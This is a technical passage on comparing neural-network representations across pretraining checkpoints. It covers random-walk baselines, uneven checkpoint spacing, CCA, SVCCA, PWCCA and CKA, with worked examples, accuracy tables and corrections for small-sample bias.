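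Other plots of a random walk look orderly too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the direction of greatest variation accounts for about 60% of the variance of a long walk, and that the path traces smooth curves when plotted along its main directions. They also studied a walk with a pull towards a minimum, which is closer to real training. In high dimensions, this walk eventually keeps wandering at a fixed distance from the minimum. If the loss depended only on this distance, it would then be flat, but the similarity to the final position would stay near zero until shortly before the end.

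The baseline needs two adjustments before it can be used for a real run, the first of which is for the learning rate. If the learning rate changes during training, √(t/T) becomes √(H_t/H_T), where H_t is the sum of the squared learning rates up to step *t*. Pythia's learning rate decays along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. With a cosine decay to zero and no warm-up, H reaches half its final value 20% of the way through training, which raises the baseline at that point from 0.45 to 0.71.

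The baseline also needs adjusting for the starting point, because real weights and activations do not start at zero. If the squared length of the initial vector equals the squared distance the whole walk covers, the constant-step baseline at 20% is √(1.2/2), or 0.77. Singh and colleagues also computed their maps after subtracting the initial weights from every checkpoint, which removes this effect.

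A curve is evidence of convergence only if it lies clearly above a baseline with the same learning-rate schedule and starting point. It should also pass a test that does not depend on the final checkpoint. In a random walk from zero with constant steps, similarity depends only on the ratio t/T, so it keeps falling as the gap between two checkpoints widens. If the representation has converged, similarity stops falling, so late in training, checkpoints 40,000 steps apart should be about as similar as those 10,000 steps apart. Even this test can't distinguish a model that has settled from one that barely moves because its learning rate is close to zero. Sharon and Dar kept the learning rate constant for this reason, but users of published checkpoints can't do this.

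These values are for cosine similarity, not CKA. In the simplest case, where every entry of an activation matrix follows its own random walk from zero, linear CKA between step *t* and the final step *T* is about (n·t/T + d)/(n + d), for *n* tokens and *d* dimensions. At 20% of training, this gives 0.2 if there are far more tokens than dimensions, but 0.6 if the numbers are equal. The cosine decay described above raises the first figure to 0.5.

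Diehl Martinez and colleagues report that CKA at 20% of training is 0.7 to 0.8 for Pythia-2.8B and about 0.5 for the 70M and 160M models. The smaller models are no closer to their final state than this idealized walk would be, so the 0.5 alone does not show that they were halfway to convergence. It also does not show that they were moving at random, because real activations start from the untrained model's vectors and move more in some directions than in others.

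A realistic CKA baseline has to be simulated. One way is to start from the published step 0 weights, add random changes that move each weight matrix as far between checkpoints as it moved in the real run, and process the same texts with the resulting models. A run with another seed gives a second comparison. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that image classifiers' predictions were much more alike within a training run than across runs. If an early checkpoint is no more similar to its own final checkpoint than to the final checkpoint from another seed, the similarity reflects what all such runs have in common.

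### Unevenly spaced checkpoints

Researchers often space checkpoints so that each has seen roughly the same multiple of the previous one's tokens, which catches early changes without processing hundreds of files. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, seven of them from the first 1% of the training tokens. This spacing works well for finding when a change begins, but comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints then cover very different amounts of training.

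The checkpoints that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list for the first stage of OLMo 3 double from step 1,000 to step 1,024,000 and then move closer together, with the last two only 814 steps apart. A random walk with constant step size would have a cosine of 0.71 between adjacent checkpoints at every doubling, then 0.96 for the next pair and 0.9997 for the last. The curve would seem to settle suddenly near the end, although the walk never slows down. The problem is milder in the 19 Pythia checkpoints of *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), which are spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step. The ratio between successive steps is about 2 up to step 2,000 and mostly 1.33 or 1.5 afterwards, which would raise the random-walk cosine from 0.71 to between 0.82 and 0.87.

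Spacing checkpoints equally in steps does not remove the rise in similarity between consecutive checkpoints, because each gap becomes a smaller fraction of the training so far. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) compares attention weights at consecutive checkpoints and interprets a late rise in their cosine similarity as a sign that the updates stabilize. That may be true, but a random walk would also produce a late rise.

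One remedy is to divide the change, 1 minus the similarity, by the number of tokens or of doublings of the token count between the two checkpoints. For a random walk sampled at Pythia's checkpoints, the change is 0.29 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and 0.0035 between steps 142,000 and 143,000. Both gaps cover the same number of tokens, so the change per token falls by a factor of 84. The change per doubling is 0.29 for the first gap and 0.35 for the second, nearly constant, as expected for a process without phases. Change per token is the right measure of absolute speed, while change per doubling is better for finding periods that stand out from steady drift. Both are approximations, because similarity does not fall linearly as the gap widens.

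Resampling the checkpoints to equal spacing avoids the division. Pythia has a checkpoint at every doubling from step 1,000 to step 128,000, which gives equal spacing on a log scale. In a full matrix on such a grid, the random walk forms a band of constant width along the diagonal, so real blocks are easier to recognize. With multi-stage models, adjacent checkpoints in a list may not follow one another in training. Ashoff and Rodu sampled five checkpoints from each of OLMo 2's three second-stage runs, and the first checkpoint of one run does not continue from the last checkpoint of another.

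*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compares each checkpoint with a later partner that has seen 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens, and dates settling to when the fraction kept between the two passes 0.70. Near the end of training, only the closest partners exist, which made the last points look settled. In the version with partners a fixed number of steps later, all 13 dates fell on the last point of the series, where the gap was shortest. The corrected rule requires at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing, two checkpoints after it, and agreement across several gap sizes. It therefore gives no date for a crossing at either of the last two checkpoints.

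### A short protocol

1. Choose a fixed set of held-out texts and a second set of a different kind. Take a few tokens from each of several thousand texts.
2. For a GPT-type model, record the last token separately from the others. Save each row's token and position, so that tokens with extreme activations are easy to remove later.
3. Record the residual stream at several depths. Add the attention and feed-forward outputs if the question concerns what a particular layer contributes.
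4. Select checkpoints at a constant ratio of tokens, and add more around any change of interest.
5. Compute the full matrix where possible, and take the convergence curve and the adjacent similarities from it.
6. Simulate a random walk with the same checkpoints, learning-rate schedule, number of tokens and metric, and plot it beside the real curve.
7. Report adjacent changes per token or per doubling, and compare late checkpoints over several gap sizes before describing the representation as settled.

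## Measuring similarity with canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, takes two activation matrices and finds the linear combinations of each matrix's columns that are most correlated with each other. SVCCA first discards directions with little variance from each matrix and then applies CCA to the rest.

### Canonical correlation

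Let X and Y be activation matrices from two checkpoints for the same *n* tokens, after subtracting each column's mean. A weight vector a combines the columns of X into a single column Xa, with one number per token, and a vector b does the same for Y. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of a and b can produce:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of aᵀΣ_XY b / (√(aᵀΣ_XX a) · √(bᵀΣ_YY b))

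Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY contain the covariances among the columns of each matrix, and Σ_XY contains those between the columns of X and the columns of Y. The second correlation, ρ₂, is the highest among combinations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the narrower matrix has no directions left. Two 768-dimensional layers therefore give 768 correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

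A computer can find all the canonical correlations at once. Let the columns of Q_X be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of X, and define Q_Y in the same way from Y. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, the factors by which this matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions.

Most studies reduce the list of canonical correlations to one number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives both the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation as standard choices. If every correlation is 0.5, the mean correlation is 0.5 and the mean squared correlation is 0.25, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

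An example with four inputs shows how this works. Take three columns:

- u = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- v = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- w = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The vectors u, v and w each have a mean of zero and a length of 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other. Let the early checkpoint be [10u, v] and the late one [10u, w]. Both checkpoints separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 by a wide margin, and they differ only in a small second column. With Q_X = [u, v] and Q_Y = [u, w], the top-left entry of Q_XᵀQ_Y is uᵀu = 1, and the other entries are 0. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5.

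The score is 0.5 with or without the factor of 10, even though that factor makes the shared column account for almost all the variance. CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions, is 0.9999 for the same matrices. A score of 0.5 is misleadingly low if the small columns are noise, but if they encode something the model uses, such as grammatical number, a score near 1 would hide a real change.

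### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA on the assumption that low-variance directions are mostly noise. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of each column in both matrices.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix separately. This gives perpendicular directions in descending order of variance, and the variance along each is proportional to its squared singular value. Keep the first directions that together hold a set share of the variance, usually 99%.
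3. Compute the canonical correlations between the two sets of retained directions.
4. Average the correlations, dividing by the number of directions in the smaller set.

In the example, both matrices have singular values 10 and 1, so u accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. At a 99% threshold, only u remains in each matrix and SVCCA is 1.0. At a 99.5% threshold, both directions remain and SVCCA is 0.5, the same as mean CCA.

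A small change in the activations can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If the factor were 9.9 instead of 10 at both checkpoints, u would hold 98.99% of the variance, and the score at the 99% threshold would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. A sudden step in an SVCCA curve may therefore mean only that one more direction is being retained. Plotting the number of retained directions below the curve makes such steps easy to recognize.

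Software can also differ in how it calculates the 99% threshold. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. By that rule, u holds only 10/11 of the total, or 90.9%, so both directions remain at the 99% threshold and the score is 0.5. *Introduction*, a tutorial notebook by the method's developers, also uses the unsquared sum. By default, the tutorial's main function averages only the highest correlations, those that make up 98% of the total, which can mislead users. In the example, this would turn a mean CCA of 0.5 into 1.0.

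Raghu and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different seeds and restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest. Without retraining, the network classified images nearly as well as before. This is some evidence that most directions can be discarded, but SVCCA ranked them by correlation between the networks, so the result doesn't show that the low-variance directions are the right ones to discard.

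### Projection weighting

Morcos and colleagues objected that averaging the correlations treats every direction as equally important, although some settle early and others keep changing. They distinguished the two groups by running CCA between an early checkpoint and one halfway through training, then comparing the 100 most and the 100 least correlated directions with the other checkpoints. Averaging mixes the two groups, so it underestimates how much of the useful representation has already settled.

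Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the average with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the *i*-th canonical direction in X, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the *j*-th column of X. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original activations. In the example, the weights are 10 for u and 1 for v, so PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91. PWCCA uses no threshold, and the score barely changes when the factor falls from 10 to 9.9.

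Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial data with 200 dimensions. Some dimensions held a signal common to both matrices, and the rest held weak, unrelated noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean also fell, while PWCCA remained nearly constant. SVCCA came between the two. The test favours PWCCA by design, because the noise had a lower variance than the signal, as PWCCA assumes.

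A disadvantage of PWCCA is that the score depends on which matrix supplies the weights. If the late checkpoint were [u, 10w], the score would be 0.91 with weights from the early checkpoint and 0.09 with weights from the late one. The first score measures how much of the early representation survives, and the second measures how much of the late representation was already present at the early checkpoint. A convergence curve should use PWCCA weights from the final checkpoint throughout, or be shown with both weightings.

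### Invariance and the number of inputs

Multiplying X by any invertible matrix A leaves every canonical correlation unchanged, because the columns of XA span the same space as those of X. Reordering the columns, rotating them, or stretching individual directions therefore does not change CCA's result. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer can undo such a change. If that layer multiplies its input by W, then replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W gives the same product.

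Kornblith and colleagues reply that the sizes of directions are not arbitrary. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. In the four-input example, CCA ignores size and gives [10u, v] and [u, 10v] a score of 1, although input 1 is close to input 2 in the first and close to input 3 in the second. SVCCA with a 99% threshold keeps only u from the first and only v from the second, so it gives a score of 0. SVCCA has the same invariance as CCA only when the retained directions span the same space.

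Invariance to all invertible maps also makes CCA useless when there are too few inputs. After centering, columns of four numbers lie in a three-dimensional space, which u, v and w span. Any three independent columns can therefore be combined to give any other centered column exactly, so the canonical correlations between two unrelated matrices of three such columns are all 1. The same happens whenever two full-rank matrices have at least as many dimensions as inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every metric with this invariance has the same problem, because an invertible map can turn either matrix into the other.

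CCA scores are inflated even when there are fewer dimensions than inputs. With 1,000 tokens, the centered columns lie in a 999-dimensional space, where two 768-dimensional subspaces must share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions. At least 537 of the 768 correlations are therefore exactly 1, so mean CCA is at least about 0.70 even if the two layers are unrelated.

The tutorial recommends using five to ten times as many inputs as neurons. Even then, random-matrix theory predicts that two unrelated random matrices of equal width will have a mean correlation of about 0.39 at five times and 0.27 at ten times. With many more inputs, the mean is roughly 0.85√(*p*/*n*) for *p* dimensions and *n* inputs, so a 768-dimensional layer needs about 55,000 tokens to reduce it to 0.1. These figures assume independent inputs, and tokens from the same document are not independent, so real text may need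 more. The tutorial also advises computing a baseline from random matrices every time, which is safer than relying on the ratio.

Its example shows how much the choice of summary matters. The developers trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits and compared a 500-neuron layer from each on 10,000 images. As a baseline, they used matrices of the same size filled with random numbers.

| Summary | Random data | Two trained networks |
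|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| PWCCA | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The same score of 0.41 can therefore come from random data under one summary and from two trained networks under another. SVCCA separates the networks from the baseline most clearly here, partly because 20 directions are few compared with 10,000 inputs. But the developers chose 20 by hand and describe both SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics.

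### Which layers settled first

The early findings with these methods are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern image classifiers and recurrent language models. Raghu and colleagues studied two kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network, and found that layers near the input settle first, although the very top layers didn't follow this order. They trained their recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text.

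The order in which layers settle is weak evidence by itself that lower layers finish learning first. A layer's activations change whenever any layer below it changes, so upper layers also reflect changes in all the layers beneath them. We would expect them to look less settled even if all the weights changed at the same rate.

Raghu and colleagues also tried an intervention they called freeze training, in which they stopped updating the layers one after another, from the bottom up, at evenly spaced times. Over ten runs, the networks classified new images slightly better than with ordinary training, and training took less computation. The lower layers evidently didn't need the later updates. The improvement might come from restricting training itself, though, since the schedule was fixed in advance rather than based on when each layer's similarity curve levelled off. The code repository, *(SV)CCA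 for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes these experiments as preliminary and lists other architectures and learning rates as open questions.

Morcos and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in recurrent language models trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. In a deeper model, however, the order changed noticeably when they averaged the correlations with a plain mean instead of PWCCA.

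In a comparison of 200 fully trained image classifiers with the same architecture, the representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. EleutherAI varied the learning rate with model size in Pythia, so some differences between Pythia models of different sizes may come from the learning rate.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA to study what their two-layer recurrent language model, trained on Wikipedia text, learned at each stage of training. They trained separate recurrent networks, called taggers, to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic category or topic. The topic was whichever of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. After each epoch, they measured the SVCCA similarity between each layer of the language model and the corresponding layer of a fully trained tagger. They reasoned that if the language model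 came to represent parts of speech, it should come to resemble a network trained only to predict them.

They measured an upper reference level by comparing the language model with a second one trained from another seed, which gave a maximum similarity of about 0.64. They measured a lower level by comparing the model with taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers were still somewhat similar to the language model, since all the networks processed the same words.

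In the recurrent layers, the tagger for broad parts of speech was the most similar to the language model, and the topic tagger was the least similar and the slowest to stabilize. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learned parts of speech early and kept learning about topic later. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to all the taggers fell and then rose. In the embedding layer, which represents each word without context, similarity declined over training as the networks specialized in different tasks.

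The topic result is hard to interpret because the language model was consistently less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model discards the context needed for topic early on and recovers some of it later. But SVCCA averages over all retained directions, so a model could encode topic well in a few of them and still differ from a specialized topic tagger in most others. The ranking also changed when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one. The fine-grained part-of-speech tagger was then the most similar to the language model, and the broad one dropped sharply. The study therefore shows that similarity to different taggers develops at different rates, but it is weaker evidence of when the model learned each property.

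The first layer of the two-layer language model converged slightly after the second, so this model did not converge from the bottom up either. Saphra and Lopez attributed this order to their much larger training set.

### What later work kept

Kornblith and colleagues made the main case for replacing SVCCA. For each layer of one network, they used each metric to find the most similar layer in a second network trained from a different seed. This should be the layer at the same position. In small image classifiers, SVCCA identified the correct layer in 9.9% of cases and PWCCA in 11.1%, compared with 99.3% for CKA. On transformers trained for translation, the gap disappeared. Depending on where in the layer they recorded activations, SVCCA did so in 76% to 90% of cases, PWCCA in 87% to 96% and CKA in 74% to 96%. The evidence against CCA is therefore much weaker for transformers, at least with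 the 75,804 tokens used in that test.

Later studies mostly still compared each layer with its own final state, but replaced the metric. According to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), a study using CKA found the same bottom-up order in Pythia, although ITDA's own measure showed only the first two layers converging. SVCCA is still in use. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) reports that mean SVCCA in a transformer fell sharply early in training and then stabilized, in all layers. Such a fall can reflect a change in the representations, but it can also occur when more directions are needed to reach the variance threshold.

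## Measuring similarity with centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two checkpoints by measuring how similar the representations of different inputs are to each other at each checkpoint, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Unlike SVCCA, it needs no variance threshold. It can also tell representations apart when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, although a small sample inflates the score.

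### From pairwise similarities to one score

Let X and Y again be activation matrices from two checkpoints for the same *n* tokens. Kornblith and colleagues define the score in four steps:

1. Compute the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of K is the dot product of the vectors for tokens *i* and *j*, so K lists how similar every pair of tokens is at the first checkpoint. L does the same for the second.
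2. Center each table by subtracting its row and column means. In matrix form, K becomes HKH, where H = I − (1/*n*)11ᵀ. Without this step, a large offset shared by all tokens would make every pair look similar at both checkpoints and push the score towards 1.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two centered tables and add up the products. Dividing by (*n* − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(*n* − 1)², which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 for testing whether two sets of variables are independent.
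4. Normalize, because HSIC quadruples if all the vectors in X double in length: CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables when each is written out as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Using the four-input vectors u, v and w from the CCA example, let the early checkpoint be [u, v] and the late one [u, w]. At the early checkpoint, input 1 is the opposite of input 4, and input 2 is the opposite of input 3. K therefore has 0.5 along the diagonal, −0.5 for these two pairs and 0 elsewhere. At the late checkpoint, the opposite pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives nonzero products only on the diagonal, and these four products of 0.25 add up to 1. The squared entries of each table add up to 2, so CKA is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, all of which comes from the similarity of each input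 to itself.

If the columns of X and Y have a mean of zero, the same score can be computed without the tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is uᵀu = 1. XᵀX and YᵀY are identity matrices, each with norm √2, so the score is again 0.5.

This is linear CKA, which uses the dot product as its kernel, the function that measures how similar two vectors are. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), can give more weight to close pairs, but it requires choosing σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and got similar results with the two kernels in most of their experiments.

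### Invariance and weighting by variance

Rotating the columns of X leaves every dot product between tokens unchanged, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying X by a constant multiplies K by the square of that constant, which the normalization cancels. This makes CKA well suited to finding reorganizations, since a change of scale alone is not one. But a CKA of 1 does not guarantee that a frozen probe will still work. For example, the matrices [u, v] and [v, u] have a CKA of 1, but a probe that reads the first column would receive v instead of u.

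Stretching a single direction changes CKA. For [u, v] and [10u, v], the numerator is 10² + 1² = 101 and the denominator is √2 × √10,001, or about 141.4, so CKA is about 0.71, whereas CCA is 1.

Writing CKA in terms of the directions from a singular value decomposition shows where this sensitivity comes from. Let pᵢ be the perpendicular unit columns for X, and λᵢ the squared singular values. Let qⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then:

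CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. If two directions are present at both checkpoints and one has ten times the spread of the other, it has 100 times the variance and its term is 10,000 times larger. Changes in low-variance directions therefore barely affect CKA. This is why [10u, v] and [10u, w] scored 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, in the CCA example. When the columns are equally large, as in [u, v] and [u, w], replacing v with w lowers CKA to 0.5.

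If all directions have the same variance and the matrices are equally wide, CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation. The two metrics therefore differ only in how they weight directions, and both are worth computing. A high CKA with a low CCA score suggests that the change is in low-variance directions, which may be noise. When one direction holds nearly all the variance in each matrix, CKA reflects little more than the squared cosine between those two directions, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) point out in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*

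### Matching layers across seeds

The best-known evidence for CKA is a test by Kornblith and colleagues of whether a metric can be used to match a layer to its counterpart in a network trained from a different seed. They used ten image classifiers and ten 12-sublayer translation transformers. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time for both.

| Metric | Image classifiers | Transformers, residual stream |
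|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | Not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel with σ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |

On the image classifiers, HSIC did not do much better than the CCA-based metrics, which shows how much the normalization in step 4 contributes. In the transformers' residual stream, however, linear CKA did worse than plain CCA. This may be because neighbouring positions in the stream differ only by what one sublayer adds. If a few large directions pass through several sublayers unchanged, linear CKA will give those sublayers almost the same score. Kornblith and colleagues did not test this explanation.

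The layer-matching test shows that CKA can ignore the arbitrary differences between seeds and still detect differences in depth. Comparing checkpoints of one run is a different problem, because they share a seed and the aim is to measure how much a given layer has changed. A metric could match layers perfectly and still miss a small but important change. The test also doesn't show whether a fall in CKA from 0.95 to 0.90 is large. A closer test would compare one layer across two Pythia runs with different seeds, and check whether each checkpoint of one run is most similar to the checkpoint at the same step of the other. This test would still assume that both runs develop at the same pace.

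Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested sensitivity directly. They deleted directions from BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They noted when the distance to the intact layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds, and how far a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen by then.

| Metric | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy (80% before deletion, 50% by chance) |
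|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the damage only when about 23 of the 768 directions were left. This test is stricter than one within a single run would be, because the measured change had to exceed the difference between seeds. But CKA's low sensitivity comes from its weighting by variance, so it applies to checkpoints too. PWCCA did best here partly because it is sensitive to almost everything. By this metric, in the same study, layer 7 of a BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model with a different seed than from any other layer of its own model.

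A comparison of models that started from the same weights is more relevant to checkpoints. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task. The copies did equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some failed on harder ones because they relied on word overlap instead of syntax. CKA, computed on the ordinary sentences alone, separated the best ten models from the worst ten in the later layers but not in the early ones. Consistent with this, when the early layers of one model were connected to the later layers of another, accuracy dropped only if the models came from different groups and were joined late in the network. CKA can therefore detect a meaningful difference between models with a common origin, but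 it may not be the best metric for this. On the same 100 models, Ding and colleagues found that the rank correlation between distance and the difference in accuracy on the harder sentences was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA.

### Memory and minibatches

The tables K and L grow with the square of the number of tokens. At four bytes per entry, each takes up 400 megabytes for 10,000 tokens and 40 gigabytes for 100,000. Linear CKA doesn't need these tables, because the formula in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses only covariance matrices, which have one row and one column per dimension. A program can read the tokens in batches and keep running totals of XᵀX, YᵀY, YᵀX and the column sums, which it needs for centering at the end. For Pythia-2.8B, with 2,560 dimensions, the three matrices take up about 80 megabytes however many tokens there are. Storing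 the totals at eight bytes per number doubles this but is safer, because subtracting a large mean at the end can magnify rounding errors.

Minibatches are useful when the kernel is not linear, or when a layer has far more dimensions than a language model's residual stream. Nguyen and colleagues compute HSIC separately for each small batch *b* and combine the results:

CKA = Σ_b HSIC₁(K_b, L_b) / √(Σ_b HSIC₁(K_b, K_b) · Σ_b HSIC₁(L_b, L_b))

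HSIC₁ is an unbiased version of HSIC, so its expected value does not depend on the batch size. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered tables with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 a column of ones. For a batch of *n* inputs:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen et al., 2020) used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, dividing it randomly each time. A table of pairwise similarities for 256 inputs takes up about 260 kilobytes. The paper also proved that the average of HSIC₁ over random divisions converges to its value on the whole dataset as the number of divisions grows. The proof requires random batches, so a batch should not consist of consecutive tokens from one document.

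The order of operations also matters. *Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators* (2024) instead computes CKA in each batch and averages the scores. This saves the same amount of memory, but with ordinary HSIC the average is as inflated as the small-batch scores. For two unrelated sets of random 768-dimensional vectors, batches of 256 would give an average of about 0.75.

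Minibatches are not always needed, even for large tables. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) used the minibatch method of Nguyen and colleagues for 25,000 images because storing all the activations took too much memory. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) computed the unbiased estimate on the full table for the same number of inputs, reading it in pieces. At four bytes per entry, a 25,000-by-25,000 table takes up 2.5 gigabytes.

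### Alternatives to CKA

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 metrics on six tests, such as whether a metric can distinguish models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of graphs, and no metric was best throughout. CKA is therefore a reasonable default for language models, although the tests used finished models, not checkpoints from pretraining, and mostly compared last layers.

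**Procrustes distance** rotates one activation matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. It is useful when changes in medium-sized directions matter. For [10u, v] and [10u, w], with both matrices scaled to a norm of 1, the squared distance is 1% of its maximum, while CKA is only 0.01% below 1. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that both matrices need the same number of dimensions, which checkpoints from one run always have. Without the scaling, the distance also includes growth in the length of the vectors. Klabunde and colleagues found that whether the matrices were scaled substantially affected which differences between models the metric detected.

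**Representational similarity analysis** also builds a table of similarities or distances between inputs for each model, but usually compares the two tables using ordinary correlation. It is most useful when one side of the comparison is not a neural network. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) used it to compare language models with recordings of human brain activity.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** finds the *k* closest inputs to each input at both checkpoints and reports the average fraction of neighbours the two lists share. It is useful for studying which inputs a model represents most similarly, because distances between far-apart inputs don't affect the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations of *n* inputs have an expected overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), or 0.1% for ten neighbours among 10,000 inputs, regardless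 of the number of dimensions. When the inputs are individual tokens, many of the nearest neighbours may be other occurrences of the same word. Using one token per text and excluding repeated words avoids this.

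## Checking whether a similarity score can be trusted

Comparing two unrelated representations on too few inputs can produce a CKA score of 0.80. A few tokens with very long vectors can push the score towards either end of its range, and two untrained models can score highly because they process the same words. Even an accurate score may reveal little about how the models behave. Most research on these problems concerns CKA, but several of the problems also affect other metrics.

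### Too few inputs

Ordinary CKA is too high in small samples because every input is similar to itself at both checkpoints, whatever the model has learned. The size of the effect follows from K and L, the tables of dot products between inputs. Let X and Y be unrelated matrices with *n* rows and *p* columns, filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is the squared length of one row, which is about *p*. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated rows, so it averages 0 and has a variance of *p*. The same is true of L. Multiplying the tables entry by entry gives *n* diagonal products of about *p*² each, while the off-diagonal products cancel out. The squared entries of either table add up to about *np*² + *n*²*p*, so:

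CKA ≈ *np*² / (*np*² + *n*²*p*) = *p* / (*n* + *p*)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for matrices of any width. When the widths are equal, it reduces to *p*/(*n* + *p* + 1), which is practically the same. This value is the floor for a given sample size, meaning the score that two checkpoints with nothing in common would get.

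| Inputs | 768 dimensions | 2,560 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Comparing models of different widths on the same small sample is therefore risky. With 1,000 inputs, the floor is 0.34 for Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and 0.72 for Pythia-2.8B. The larger model would seem to settle earlier even if both developed in the same way.

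The bias also makes changes in similarity look smaller than they are. With *n* inputs and *p* dimensions, ordinary CKA is roughly (*p* + *nc*)/(*p* + *n*), where *c* is the score on unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, scores that should range from 0 to 1 range from 0.80 to 1 instead, and a fall in true similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 appears as a fall from 0.98 to 0.90.

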